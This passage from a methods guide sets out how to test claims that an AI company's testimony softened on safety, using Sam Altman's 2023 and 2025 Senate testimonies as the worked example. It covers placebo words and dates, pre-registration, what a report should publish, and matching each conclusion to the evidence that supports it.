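|---|---|---|---|
| "tool" | 29 | 5 | 6.5 → 3.7 |
| "help" | 29 | 4 | 6.5 → 3.0 |
| "people" | 14 | 9 | 3.1 → 6.7 |
| All three | 72 | 18 | 16.1 → 13.5 |

The combined rate of the placebo words fell by 17%, compared with 91% for "safe". The fall in "safe" is therefore much larger than a general shift in vocabulary would explain. A placebo test needs a list of words because single words can vary widely. "People" more than doubled and "help" fell by over half, so an analyst who chose one word after seeing the results could make the test pass or fail. In a real study, the analyst would fix the list before opening the texts.

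A placebo date is one at which nobody claims anything changed. Suppose an analyst has ten similar statements from a company and believes its language softened between the seventh and the eighth. The analyst calculates the change across all nine gaps between neighboring statements, using the other eight as placebo dates. If nothing unusual happened at the suspected gap, it would still show the largest fall by chance one time in nine, or 11%. If its fall is only the fourth largest, that would suggest the company's wording often varies by that much.

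This test isn't possible with Altman's prepared texts alone, because two testimonies have only one gap. His three statements on licensing from 2023 give a rough substitute. He told senators that the government "might consider" licensing, wrote in his prepared text for the same hearing that the government "should consider" it, and five weeks later wrote "we support" it. There is no sign that OpenAI's policy changed in those weeks, although the wording, taken in that order, looks increasingly enthusiastic. Differences of this size can come from genre alone, so an analyst should discount similar differences between 2023 and 2025.

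### What to publish with the result

A report should first state which kind of softening it tested. The Altman comparison tests for lower salience and for weaker support for one rule. It doesn't test whether OpenAI loosened a commitment, and a headline that said only "softened" could lead readers to assume that OpenAI had.

The analyst should timestamp the dictionary, codebook, baselines and dates before starting the analysis. This is difficult with famous documents, because most people who study AI policy already know roughly what Altman told the Senate. One solution is to develop the rules on these two testimonies and then apply them unchanged to documents the analyst hasn't read, such as testimony by other companies.

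To repeat the work, readers also need the saved texts, a list of every hit with the sentence around it, and every code with the passage that supports it. If two coders disagreed, the report should show both codes so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on which one is used. For example, one coder might treat "might consider" as tentative support while another treats it as no position.

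Finally, the report should quote the passages that produce the result. For the Altman pair, it should quote the 2023 sentence on licensing, the two neighboring sentences from 2025 that mention safety and risk, and Cruz's question with the reply. Quoting "disastrous" without the question would omit the context that most limits what can be inferred from the word.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

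A conclusion should claim no more than the evidence supports. The example sentences below are ordered from easiest to hardest to support.

| Model sentence | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| "Mentions of safety fell from 8.5 to 0.7 per 1,000 words between Altman's two prepared testimonies." | Both full texts and a stated counting rule |
| "Altman's 2025 prepared testimony did not repeat his 2023 request for licensing." | A complete reading of both texts for one stated proposition |
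| "OpenAI gave less attention to safety in its testimony in 2025 than in 2023." | Several testimonies from each year, with hits read in context, intervals, placebo tests and all reasonable specifications |
| "OpenAI's support for this rule changed." | Explicit positions on the same proposition at both dates, in comparable texts, with conditions and scope recorded and two people coding |
| "OpenAI removed this commitment." | The old and new versions of the document that contains it, and a search for it in companion documents |

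The two testimonies fully support the sentences about mentions and the missing request, but one testimony from each year is not enough to support the sentence about OpenAI's testimony in general.

The two statements come close to supporting a claim that OpenAI's position on licensing changed. A careful version would be: "In June 2023 Altman supported licensing for future, highly capable models, and in May 2025 he called heavy-handed prior approval disastrous." That wording shows that the statements aren't quite about the same proposition. It also gives dates, which matter because by September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements.

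An analyst can't conclude from the testimonies that OpenAI removed a commitment. In 2023, Altman wrote that the company "will also be increasingly cautious" in creating and deploying more capable models, and he didn't repeat this in 2025. But new testimony doesn't replace old testimony the way a new version of a safety framework replaces the previous one, so leaving the promise out didn't withdraw it. To support that conclusion, the analyst would need a later document in which the company revised or revoked the promise.
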